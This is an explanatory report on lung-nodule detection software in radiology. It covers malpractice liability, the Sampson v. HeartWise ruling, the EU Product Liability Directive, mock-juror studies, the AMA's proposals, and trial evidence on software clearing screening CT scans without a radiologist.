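Expert witnesses usually tell the court what a competent radiologist would have done. Competent radiologists regularly miss small nodules, so a miss is not automatically negligent. An expert who knows where the tumour later grew also knows where to look on the earlier scan, which makes it hard to judge the miss fairly.

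A lung cancer lawsuit can depend on whether a delayed diagnosis caused the patient's death. Suppose that 65% of patients survive five years if doctors find the cancer early and 10% if they find it late. Of 100 patients diagnosed late, 90 die within five years, and 35 of those would have died even with an early diagnosis. The delay therefore accounts for 55 of the 90 deaths, or 61%, which meets the "more likely than not" standard that American courts use in civil cases. If the delay had reduced survival only to 45%, it would account for 20 of 55 deaths, or 36%. The claim would fail under the ordinary rule, although some states let patients claim for a lost chance of survival.

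### The hospital and the manufacturer

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence, so a hospital that employs the radiologist usually shares the liability. Many American radiologists work for separate practices instead, in which case the hospital may avoid this kind of liability unless it led patients to believe that the radiologist was on its staff.

A hospital can also be negligent itself. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from the malpractice insurance provider NSO, lists three sources of error: wrong output, a clinician who does not follow correct output, and poor integration into the workflow. The hospital controls most of the integration. It might run the software on slices that are too thick, ignore a warning about an update, or show the software's marks from the start when the device's label permits only second reading.

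Claims against the manufacturer usually fall under product liability. Depending on the state, the patient has to show a faulty design, a fault in the particular product or an inadequate warning. Fujifilm's detector found 78.3% of nodules in the company's own test, so some misses are expected. A patient would have a stronger claim if the manufacturer knew that an update had made its software miss more part-solid nodules and did not tell hospitals.

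Manufacturers have other defences. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. A manufacturer can also argue that it only had to warn the doctor, who then had to use the warning on the patient's behalf. NSO also lists preemption, where federal law overrides a state-law claim. Preemption mainly protects devices that went through the FDA's full approval process. The 510(k) clearance that nodule detectors receive usually does not block such claims.

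### Sampson v. HeartWise

There is very little case law on radiology AI, and apparently no published appeals court decision on who pays when a radiologist and a nodule detector both get a chest CT wrong. One reason, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, is that most malpractice cases settle out of court and leave no public record, while the rest can take years. Lawyers therefore have to reason from cases about other medical software.

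*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites one such case, Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023. The facts below come from the judgment (Justia, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*).

Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, offered a heart-screening programme under licence from HeartWise. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where staff entered them into its software. The software labelled each result normal or abnormal by fixed rules. HeartWise then sent the report back to the clinic without having any of its own doctors look at it.

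Joshua Sampson, 29, went to the clinic in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The report classified the ultrasound measurements of his heart as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images themselves before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner essentially told him that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later, and an autopsy found a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

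His widow sued for wrongful death, alleging negligence and fraud. The trial court ruled for every defendant without a trial, but the Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling.

| Allegation | Against | Supreme Court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | HeartWise | Failed |
| Fraud | HeartWise | Revived, because there was evidence that its website had influenced Sampson's choice |
| Negligence | The clinic and its two doctors | Revived, because they had never asked for a ruling on it |
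| Fraud | The clinic | Failed, because there was no evidence that its waiting-room advertising had changed what Sampson did |

The decision therefore did not settle whether the doctors had been negligent. The court sent that question back to the trial court.

The developer escaped liability partly because its licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Bettelheim reports only this reason, but the court also held that interpreting scans, diagnosing disease and referring patients were the doctors' job.

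But the court accepted that a serious mistake in HeartWise's report could foreseeably injure a patient. It said HeartWise would have been responsible for entering the data wrongly or building inaccurate rules into the software. The widow had alleged neither mistake and had no evidence of either. Her cardiology expert said the programme was built for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint did not include that allegation and her experts did not support it.

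A contract that leaves decisions to doctors can therefore protect a developer from claims about the doctors' judgment, but not necessarily from claims about faults in the software. A patient who sued the maker of a nodule detector would need evidence about the detector, such as proof that it found far fewer nodules than its maker had stated. The revived fraud claim suggests that a company could also be liable for what it promises patients in advertising, whatever its contract with the hospital. However, the judgment binds only Alabama's courts, and HeartWise's software did not read images.

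### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Patients in the European Union will soon find it easier to sue a manufacturer. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so a nodule detector installed in 2025 stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

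The new directive explicitly defines software, including AI that runs in the cloud, as a product. Liability is strict, so the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts must consider its instructions and foreseeable uses.

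A patient could rarely prove a defect inside a neural network without help. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

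The directive also weakens the defence that a doctor made the final decision. If a defect and a radiologist's mistake both contributed to the harm, the mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer cannot exclude that liability through its contract with the hospital. A licence like HeartWise's would therefore protect the manufacturer much less in Europe, if the patient could prove a defect. National law still governs negligence by doctors and hospitals.

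### Three wrong diagnoses

When the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer, the radiologist is liable if a competent colleague would have seen it. That the software didn't mark the cancer is a poor excuse, because the radiologist has to search the whole scan anyway. The manufacturer can cite the software's published sensitivity to argue that some misses are normal. The hospital's position depends on how it set up the software. For example, the patient would have a reasonable claim against the hospital if the cancer was part-solid and the hospital had not told its radiologists that it had switched on a mode that hides such nodules.

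A radiologist who dismisses a correct mark has a weaker defence, because the mark shows that the cancer was detectable on the original scan and gave the radiologist a chance to reconsider. The manufacturer's defence is strongest in this case, since its product worked. The radiologist would have to argue that the spot looked harmless and that a competent colleague could have dismissed it too. That argument is plausible for some cancers, because radiologists in the 340-scan reader study made the same mistake.

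A radiologist might accept a false mark and report a normal blood vessel as a new nodule, and the needle biopsy that follows might collapse the patient's lung. The radiologist could have checked the mark by scrolling through the neighbouring slices, so a negligence claim may well succeed. The doctor who ordered the biopsy and the one who performed it might also be responsible, if either should have noticed that there was no nodule. A single false mark would rarely prove that the software is defective, because the manufacturer expects the radiologist to reject some marks.

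If the nodule was real but benign, a radiologist who measured it correctly and followed Lung-RADS has probably met the standard of care, even if the biopsy turned out to be unnecessary and harmed the patient. The patient may then have no claim against anyone.

### How mock jurors judge a missed cancer

With so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In 2025 Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment with two such cases, in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged the brain bleed case and 682 the lung cancer case. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of each case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share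 who sided with the patient.

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

For lung cancer, 78.7% of participants found the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged the disease, and 63.5% did when the AI had missed it too. If the five groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for this 15-point gap is roughly 5 to 26 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants were not significantly less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the cancer than when no AI was used.

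Disclosing error rates helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain-bleed case. In the lung cancer case, the reductions were only 7 and 6 points, which could easily be due to chance with groups of about 136 people. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people may assume AI is "magic" until they hear how often it makes mistakes.

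The error rates in the experiment also differ greatly from those in lung screening. At a cancer rate of 0.5%, even fairly accurate software can be wrong in nearly 98% of its positive results, so a defence lawyer could present a much more striking figure than the experiment's 50%. The experiment's 1% error rate for negative results, though it sounds low, is twice the error rate of calling every screening scan negative without looking. Jurors would need an expert to explain these figures.

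### Does a second reading protect the radiologist?

In March 2026, some of the same researchers published an experiment on the order of reading. They gave 282 people the brain-bleed case. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist found no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's output. Penn State describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the difference is 22 percentage points, or about 41% in relative terms.

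The experiment had no version without AI, but the 2025 experiment used the same case and its results were consistent. In 2025, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed, and 56.3% did when there was no AI. Reading twice seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the software. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments had different participants.

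The result is a little odd because the radiologist overlooked the same bleed in both versions, with the same consequences for the patient. Participants may have taken the second reading as a sign of care or as evidence that the bleed was hard to see, but the researchers did not test the reasons.

For nodule software, the single reading resembles concurrent reading and the double reading resembles second reading. If real juries thought the same way, second reading, which requires an extra pass through the scan, would give the radiologist better legal protection. The radiologist would need some record of having read the scan before the marks appeared, because a hospital's second-reader policy would not be enough on its own.

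### What the experiments leave out

Participants in these experiments judged a short description of a case, whereas real jurors see the scan, hear experts on both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the evidence with one another. 2 Minute Medicine (2025) lists the lack of detail as a limitation of the first experiment. An expert who showed the jury how faint the cancer was might affect the verdict more than anything the AI did.

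The participants also decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, not whether the delay harmed the patient or how much money to award. A patient who proves a breach of that duty can still lose on causation. A judge might also exclude the AI's output or its error rates from the trial.

The percentages are therefore poor predictions of how often radiologists would lose. The differences between groups are more informative, because random assignment makes it likely that the AI's role caused them. In real cases, this effect may appear mainly in settlements, if lawyers believe that a dismissed mark would look bad in court. Neither experiment tested whether jurors would punish a radiologist for trusting the software too much, because neither included a false mark that led to a biopsy.

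### Defensive follow-up

Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because a disagreement that proves wrong will be used against them. A radiologist worried about being sued may recommend another scan for a spot the AI marked, even when it is almost certainly harmless. Patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, which also raise healthcare costs for everyone.

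Even a small amount of this behaviour could lead to many unnecessary scans. Suppose 1,000 people have a screening scan, five of them have cancer, and the software marks four of the cancers but also makes an average of one false mark per scan. If fear of a lawsuit led radiologists to recommend follow-up for just 2% of the false marks, up to 20 people would have an unnecessary scan, five times the number of cancers the software marked.

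Nobody seems to have measured how often radiologists using nodule software recommend follow-up because they fear lawsuits. The mock-juror experiments tested members of the public, not radiologists. In the Seoul trial, radiologists recommended follow-up CT about twice as often with AI, but they also reported many more nodules, which could explain the increase without fear of lawsuits. The concern is still reasonable, because dismissing a cancer can lead to a large claim, while a patient who has one extra low-dose CT is unlikely to sue.

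### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, made two sets of proposals in autumn 2026. In October it published a framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of the technology's development and use is outside their control. The AMA holds that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

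The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Under such a clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A hospital that signs one in the vendor's favour may have to pay even when the software was at fault.

In November the AMA went further and called for new federal and state laws. Bettelheim reports four main demands:

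- Physicians should have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance.
- Companies should have to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product.

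In Bettelheim's account, hospitals and manufacturers have not answered these demands directly. Hospitals find it hard to spot faults in systems whose workings they can't see, so they generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI performs. This fits the AMA's wish to move responsibility towards companies, but not its wish to hold hospitals responsible for tools they make compulsory.

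AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has addressed the FDA rather than the AMA. It wants the agency to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk. A manufacturer could hold this position on regulation and still accept more liability. But monitoring devices after sale would produce much of the performance data that the AMA wants companies to disclose.

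For now, hospitals and vendors settle much of this in private contracts. NSO advises healthcare providers to negotiate for indemnification, insurance held by the developer, and information that helps them monitor the product. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that vendors may resist broad indemnification. A large hospital group can probably get better terms than a small radiology practice.

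There are some signs that companies will accept some of the risk. Anderson said at Newsweek's summit that Utah was considering shared liability and that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, had bought malpractice insurance. However, renewing prescriptions differs from reading scans, and Doctronic's AI works more independently than a nodule detector.

### Is it fair to blame a radiologist who could not check?

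The AMA's argument implies that a radiologist who lacks the time or information to check the software should not carry full liability. This is persuasive for some errors, but it doesn't justify a general exemption from liability.

A radiologist can check a mark against the original images much more easily than a cancer-risk score. If a radiologist relied on a low score from a properly tested product and a software fault made the score wrong, the manufacturer was much better placed to prevent the harm. An unmarked cancer falls between these two cases, because the radiologist can't know why the software left it unmarked, but looking for it was part of the job before AI existed.

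Lack of time is a better argument for making the hospital share the liability than for excusing the radiologist. A heavy workload is generally no defence to negligence, and patients have no say in how many scans a radiologist reads. But the hospital may well have set the pace. In Sokolovskaya and colleagues' small experiment, doubling the reading speed raised the number of scans with major misses from 6 to 16. If a hospital demanded that speed, about 10 of the 16 would be due to its decision, and it seems unfair to hold only the radiologists liable for them. The argument is weaker for radiologists who own their practice and earn more by reading faster.

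The AMA's proposed protection might also cover fewer nodule errors than it appears to. It would apply when physicians use a product as intended, and the intended use of a nodule detector includes the radiologist's own review of the scan. A radiologist who accepts marks without looking at them doesn't meet that condition. If a radiologist reviews the scan properly and still misses a cancer, a lawyer could treat the miss as a separate error by the radiologist rather than a fault in the product.

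If the law excused the radiologist and the manufacturer could show that its product met its stated accuracy, an injured patient might have nobody to claim compensation from. Radiologists would also have less reason to check the AI's marks carefully. Shared liability would better avoid both problems. The radiologist would be liable for what the images showed, the hospital for workload and installation, and the manufacturer for faults and undisclosed limitations.

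A court would have to know what the radiologist saw to divide liability this way. That evidence may be missing, because some nodule software deletes the marks that a radiologist rejects. Hospitals would need to keep every mark, the time it appeared and the radiologist's decision. Those records would sometimes help the patient and sometimes the radiologist, which may be one reason hospitals hesitate to keep them.

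## Could software clear some scans without a radiologist?

Software could probably clear many screening scans without a radiologist while missing only a few more cancers than radiologists do, but nobody appears to have tried this on lung CT with real patients. Most of the device labels, payment rules and screening standards described earlier assume a human reader, so a hospital couldn't simply start doing this today.

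### How much time would it save?

If software clears a share *c* of scans, radiologists read only the remaining 1 − *c*, so the same number of radiologists can handle up to 1/(1 − *c*) times as many scans. For example, if software cleared three quarters of scans, they could handle up to four times as many.

Software that clears scans saves less time if those scans are the quick ones. That seems likely, because a scan without nodules has nothing to measure or compare. Suppose a radiologist spends two minutes on each of 75 scans without nodules and eight minutes on each of 25 scans with them, or 350 minutes in total. If software cleared the 75 scans, it would save 150 minutes, or 43% of the time. The radiologist could then handle 1.75 times as many scans, compared with four times as many if every scan took equally long.

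In a 2025 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, Meesun Lee and colleagues in Seoul used low-dose CTs of 366 people from an earlier screening trial. One of five readers interpreted each scan with and without software. The researchers estimated that if radiologists had read only the scans with a positive AI result, they would have skipped 15.3% of the scans and the average reading time would have fallen from 164 to 143 seconds, according to AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?* Hall's *What is the Best Use of AI in CT Lung Cancer Screening?* (2025) gives the saving as 12%.

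If that average counts each skipped scan as zero seconds, the cleared scans had taken about 137 seconds each to review and the others about 169. In that case, the cleared scans were only a little quicker to review, and the saving was small mainly because the software cleared so few. The software seems cautious, since it gave a higher Lung-RADS category than the radiologist on 38.8% of scans.

First reading also reduced false alarms slightly, because a person is called back only if both the software and the radiologist find something. The share of people recalled fell from 22.1% to 20.8%, according to the review *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*. Few people in the study had lung cancer, so the study can't show how many cancers first reading would miss.

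### Evidence from screening trials

In *AI could speed up CT lung cancer screening*, Yee describes a 2022 study of 283 people in Moscow that projected software could cut radiologists' workload by 77% to 87%. The study counted nodules rather than scans, and everyone in it had at least one nodule, so the figure doesn't show how many scans software could clear.

The best evidence on cancers comes from Italy, where Ledda, Valsecchi and colleagues (2026) ran software on 4,104 first-round scans from the BioMILD screening trial and compared the results with the original human readings (*Potential for AI as first reader in lung cancer screening*). They counted Lung-RADS categories 1 and 2 as negative and 3 and 4 as positive. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 68 of the people scanned within two years.

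| Measure | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers called negative | 6 of 68 | 7 of 68 |
| Sensitivity for cancer | 91.2% | 89.7% |
| Specificity | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 6.0% | 13.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 99.8% |

A difference of one cancer doesn't show whether the software or the radiologists were better at finding cancers. With 6 misses among 68 cancers, the software's true miss rate could plausibly be from 4% to 18%. The difference in specificity is much too large to be chance. The software called about 25% of scans positive, and the radiologists about 11%. When the software reads first, its extra positives take up radiologists' time but need not cause unnecessary follow-up, because a radiologist reads every scan that the software calls positive.

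Ledda and colleagues project a 74.7% cut in reading workload. This is essentially the share of scans the software called negative, so it holds only if those scans take as long to read as the others.

*Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study* (Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Coreline Soft's software on 1,252 first-round British scans. The software called a scan negative if it found no nodule of at least 100 mm³ (about 5.8 mm in diameter). It detected all 31 cancers but measured one as smaller than the threshold, so it called that scan negative.

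The paper nevertheless concludes that first reading "does not lead to missed lung cancers", and Healthcare in Europe's *AI shows potential for workload reduction in lung cancer screening* reports that the software flagged every confirmed case. Both statements are too strong. A radiologist applying the same size threshold might also have called that scan negative, but could have noticed a suspicious shape.

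The study's headline figure, a maximum workload reduction of 79%, is also hard to reconcile with its other results. An expert panel called 815 of the scans negative and agreed with 92% of the software's negative results, so the software can have called at most about 886 scans negative, or 71%. *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that the software found nodules of at least 100 mm³ in 34% of participants, which leaves 66% to clear. The maximum reduction is therefore probably closer to two thirds.

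The software can't use shape to recognise harmless nodules on the fissures between the lobes, so Jiang and colleagues examined whether radiologists would have to review many extra scans because of them. These nodules were the only reason for review in 1.9% of participants, and none was cancer.

The software did much better than radiologists in a larger European trial, 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN. *Feasibility of AI as first reader* (Walstra, Lancaster and colleagues, 2025) compared the software and the radiologists with an expert panel on 3,678 first-round scans. The software wrongly classified 31 scans as negative, and the radiologists 407. As first reader, the software would have missed 3 of the 102 people who needed referral, and the radiologists 12.

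However, these errors are mistakes about nodule size, not missed cancers. Of the radiologists' 407 errors, 403 concerned nodules of intermediate size, and only 8 of the people with these nodules needed referral after a repeat scan three months later. The British and European studies used software from the same company and shared several researchers, so they aren't fully independent of each other.

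A Swedish pilot gives a lower estimate of the saving. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues (2026) ran Siemens' AI-Rad Companion on the scans of 990 women. The software correctly called 49% of them negative. It missed or underrated nodules in 29 of the 207 women who needed a repeat scan or referral, but in none of the 15 whom doctors treated for lung cancer.

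Grundberg and colleagues point out that all 29 would count as negative under newer European criteria. But the software detects only solid nodules and the solid parts of part-solid ones. Another 14 women with nodules large enough for referral, mostly small ground-glass ones, had no diagnosis or treatment when the study closed. The radiologists could also see the software's report while reading the scans, so their readings were not an independent check on the software.

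| Scans | Share the software could clear | Maximum increase in capacity | Cancers called negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 4,104 | 74.7% | 4.0 times | 6 of 68 |
| Britain, 1,252 | About 66% | 2.9 times | 1 of 31 |
| Stockholm, 990 | 49% | 2.0 times | 0 of 15 |
| Seoul, 366 | 15.3% | 1.2 times | Too few cancers to judge |

The shares differ partly because each study defined a negative scan differently. A program that clears scans with small nodules will clear far more than one that sends every scan with a mark to a radiologist.

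### What would happen to 10,000 people?

At the Italian rate, 10,000 scans would include about 166 cancers. The software would clear about 7,460 scans, including 15 with cancer, and pass the other 2,540 to radiologists. Radiologists would find a cancer only if the software flagged the scan and they then recognised the disease. The number of cancers found therefore depends on whether the software and the radiologists miss the same ones.

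| | Radiologists read everything | First reading, independent errors | First reading, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans a radiologist reads | 10,000 | 2,540 | 2,540 |
| Cancers the software clears | None | 15 | 15 |
| Cancers the radiologist reads but misses | 17 | 16 | 2 |
| Cancers found | 149 | 135 | 149 |

When the software and the radiologist make the same errors, the radiologist's check of the software's marks is less effective. In first reading, where the software clears some scans without a radiologist, these shared errors don't add to the number of missed cancers, because the radiologist would have missed the same ones. If the errors are independent, first reading misses 14 more cancers, about one in 11 of those that radiologists would have found by reading every scan.

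The real number is probably between none and 14. The Italian study counted cancers diagnosed up to two years after the scan, and some of them may not have been visible on that scan, in which case nobody could have found them. Radiologists might also read the flagged scans more carefully, because almost 6% of them would show cancer, compared with 1.7% of all scans.

The software and the radiologists agreed on 83.5% of the Italian scans. From this figure and the share of scans that each called negative, we can estimate that in every 10,000 scans, the software cleared only about 120 that the radiologists had called positive. At most 15 of those 120 people had cancer, so at least 105 would have avoided an unnecessary repeat scan or further tests.

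### Why a negative predictive value of 99.8% is not impressive

When cancer is rare, almost any software has a high negative predictive value, though developers often cite this figure to promote first reading. The table holds specificity at the Italian figure of 75.7% and changes only the share of cancers the software catches.

| Sensitivity for cancer | Negative predictive value at 166 cancers per 10,000 | At 50 per 10,000 |
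|---|---|---|
| 91.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| 24.3% (no better than clearing scans at random) | 98.3% | 99.5% |

At the 0.5% cancer rate used earlier for screening, software that missed half of all cancers could still have a negative predictive value of 99.7%. Sensitivity for cancer is more informative, provided the study included enough cancers. In the British study, the software missed one of only 31 cancers, which is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 16%.

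### Other diseases on cleared scans

A nodule detector that clears a scan has checked it only for nodules. In an English screening study of 12,773 people, 2.0% had lung cancer and 2.0% had other findings that needed action, including suspected cancers outside the chest, according to 2 Minute Medicine. If these other findings were equally common on cleared scans, about 149 of the 7,460 people whose scans the software cleared would have one, which is ten times the number of lung cancers on those scans.

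Screening programmes expect radiologists to report some of these findings. According to *Design of the first national lung cancer screening program*, Croatia's reports cover emphysema, calcium in the heart's arteries and the width of the aorta and pulmonary artery. The Stockholm radiologists also recorded enlarged lymph nodes, osteoporosis and scarring lung diseases.

Some incidental findings lead to treatment, but others lead only to more tests. First-reader studies rarely measure how many of these findings are missed when no radiologist reads the scan. *Artificial Intelligence in Low-Dose Computed Tomography Lung Cancer Screening*, a 2026 review, notes that most validation studies are retrospective and don't fully capture incidental findings.

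A radiologist could look briefly at each cleared scan for other diseases, but this would use up much of the saving. Radiologists would have needed about 284 hours to read the 7,460 cleared scans at 137 seconds each, the time estimated from the Seoul study. A one-minute look at each would take 124 hours. Human review would also limit speed again, and a hurried look might miss a good deal.

The alternative is software that also checks for other diseases. The ASCO Post's *Beyond Nodule Detection* reports that the physician James Mulshine and the actuary Bruce Pyenson argue that chest CTs contain much anatomical information beyond nodules. Programs that measure emphysema or calcium already exist, but each would need evidence that it could safely replace a radiologist's review, and together they would flag more scans. If three programs each cleared 75% of scans independently, all three would clear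 only about 42%.

### Does Vara's certification settle the question?

On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. MedTech Dive describes this as Europe's first authorization for such software. The software is in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk class under the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

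The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the certificate covers only organised breast screening, not women with symptoms, and that at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software does not classify as clearly normal. Whether a screening programme may use the software depends on national guidelines, and Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately.

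In the main study behind the product, radiologists read the mammograms themselves and chose when to use the software. Among 463,094 women in Germany, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without it. The study shows that the software can help radiologists, but it did not test whether the software can safely replace them on normal mammograms.

Even strong evidence from mammography would not settle whether software could clear lung CT scans without a radiologist. A mammogram shows little besides the breast, so leaving one unread loses less information about other diseases. Lung screening also depends heavily on whether nodules are new or growing. The Italian, British and 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN studies all used first-round scans, whereas most scans in an established yearly programme are repeats. A 5 mm solid nodule usually needs no early follow-up on a first scan but may need it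 if it is new on a repeat scan. Software that cleared repeat scans by nodule size alone would miss this difference.

Vara's monitoring system may be more relevant to lung CT than Vara's accuracy figures. The system tracks changes in equipment, cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if the numbers move outside set limits. These checks matter because software can perform differently on different machines. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen found that mammography AI performed poorly on one device even with a threshold set for that device.

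Monitoring the software would be difficult on lung CT. If radiologists audited a random 5% of the 7,460 cleared scans, or 373 scans, they could expect to find less than one missed cancer, and only one or two if the software's miss rate doubled. Nodules that a radiologist would have followed up are a better warning sign, because about six of the audited scans would have them.

### Is anyone running a trial?

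There appears to be no prospective trial in which software clears lung CTs without a radiologist. Both registered trials mentioned earlier, including the one listed by Syfrah, compare AI-assisted reading with ordinary reading. In the larger one, Guangzhou Medical University's *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Performance and Healthcare Costs*, each community health centre will use only one of the two methods.

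In *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, Tong, Nischwitz and colleagues (2026) say they know of no study that has reported how AI changes workload in lung screening, although several have measured reading times in experiments. The cuts of 75% and 79% are projections. The European Lung Foundation's (2026) summary of a review of commercial software also reports very little testing in real screening and no research on patient outcomes or costs.

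The size of the necessary trial may be one reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed cancers from 17 to 31 per 10,000 people, as in the example with independent errors, researchers would need roughly 19,000 people in each group. At a cancer rate of 0.5%, they would need several times as many.

A cheaper first step would be to run the software in the background of a screening programme and record which scans it would have cleared. Radiologists would still read every scan as usual, without seeing the software's decisions, so patients would face no added risk. The programme could then count the cancers and other diseases that radiologists found on the scans the software would have cleared. This would measure how far the software's errors overlap with the radiologists' errors, but it would not show how radiologists behave when they read only flagged scans.

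### The cases for and against

The main argument for first reading is capacity. In a survey of European lung-screening professionals by Tong and colleagues, 17 of 34 respondents said that nodule software had not changed their workload, 11 said it had reduced it and 6 said it had increased it. That software only assists radiologists. If a programme's radiologists had time for 10,000 scans, first reading could let them cover about 39,000. They would then find about 530 cancers instead of 149, even with independent errors.

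This argument depends on whether a shortage of radiologists is what limits screening. Tong and colleagues cite an estimate that a full British programme would need 75 more radiologists and 184 more radiographers, the staff who take the scans. Software that clears scans would not reduce the need for radiographers. If low attendance or too few scanners limited screening, using the software would save money but find no additional cancers, and it could miss up to 14 more per 10,000 people.

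Supporters can also fairly point out that radiologists miss cancers. In the Italian data, radiologists missed as many as the software did, within the margin of error. The screening researcher David Yankelevitz has called fully automated lung screening the "dream", according to The ASCO Post.

However, *Pulmonary nodules*, an October 2026 review, argues that detection software works best as an aid to radiologists, because reading a screening scan also involves measuring nodules, comparing the scan with earlier ones and recommending care. The software in the Italian and British studies did measure or categorise nodules, so this objection is weaker for first-round scans than for repeat scans.

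A more serious objection is that software can repeat one error across every hospital that uses it. A radiologist who tends to overlook ground-glass nodules affects only the scans that radiologist reads, and a colleague may notice the habit. An update that made the software overlook them could affect thousands of people before anyone compared the results, since nobody would have opened those scans. It is also unclear how courts would divide the blame between the hospital and the manufacturer.

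The current evidence doesn't justify leaving scans unread in a programme that has enough radiologists. Where two radiologists read each scan, as in Stockholm, a safer first step could be to have the software replace the second radiologist on the scans it marks as negative. Based on the Italian figures, screening 10,000 people would take 12,540 readings instead of 20,000, a cut of 37%. One radiologist would still check every scan for nodules and other diseases.
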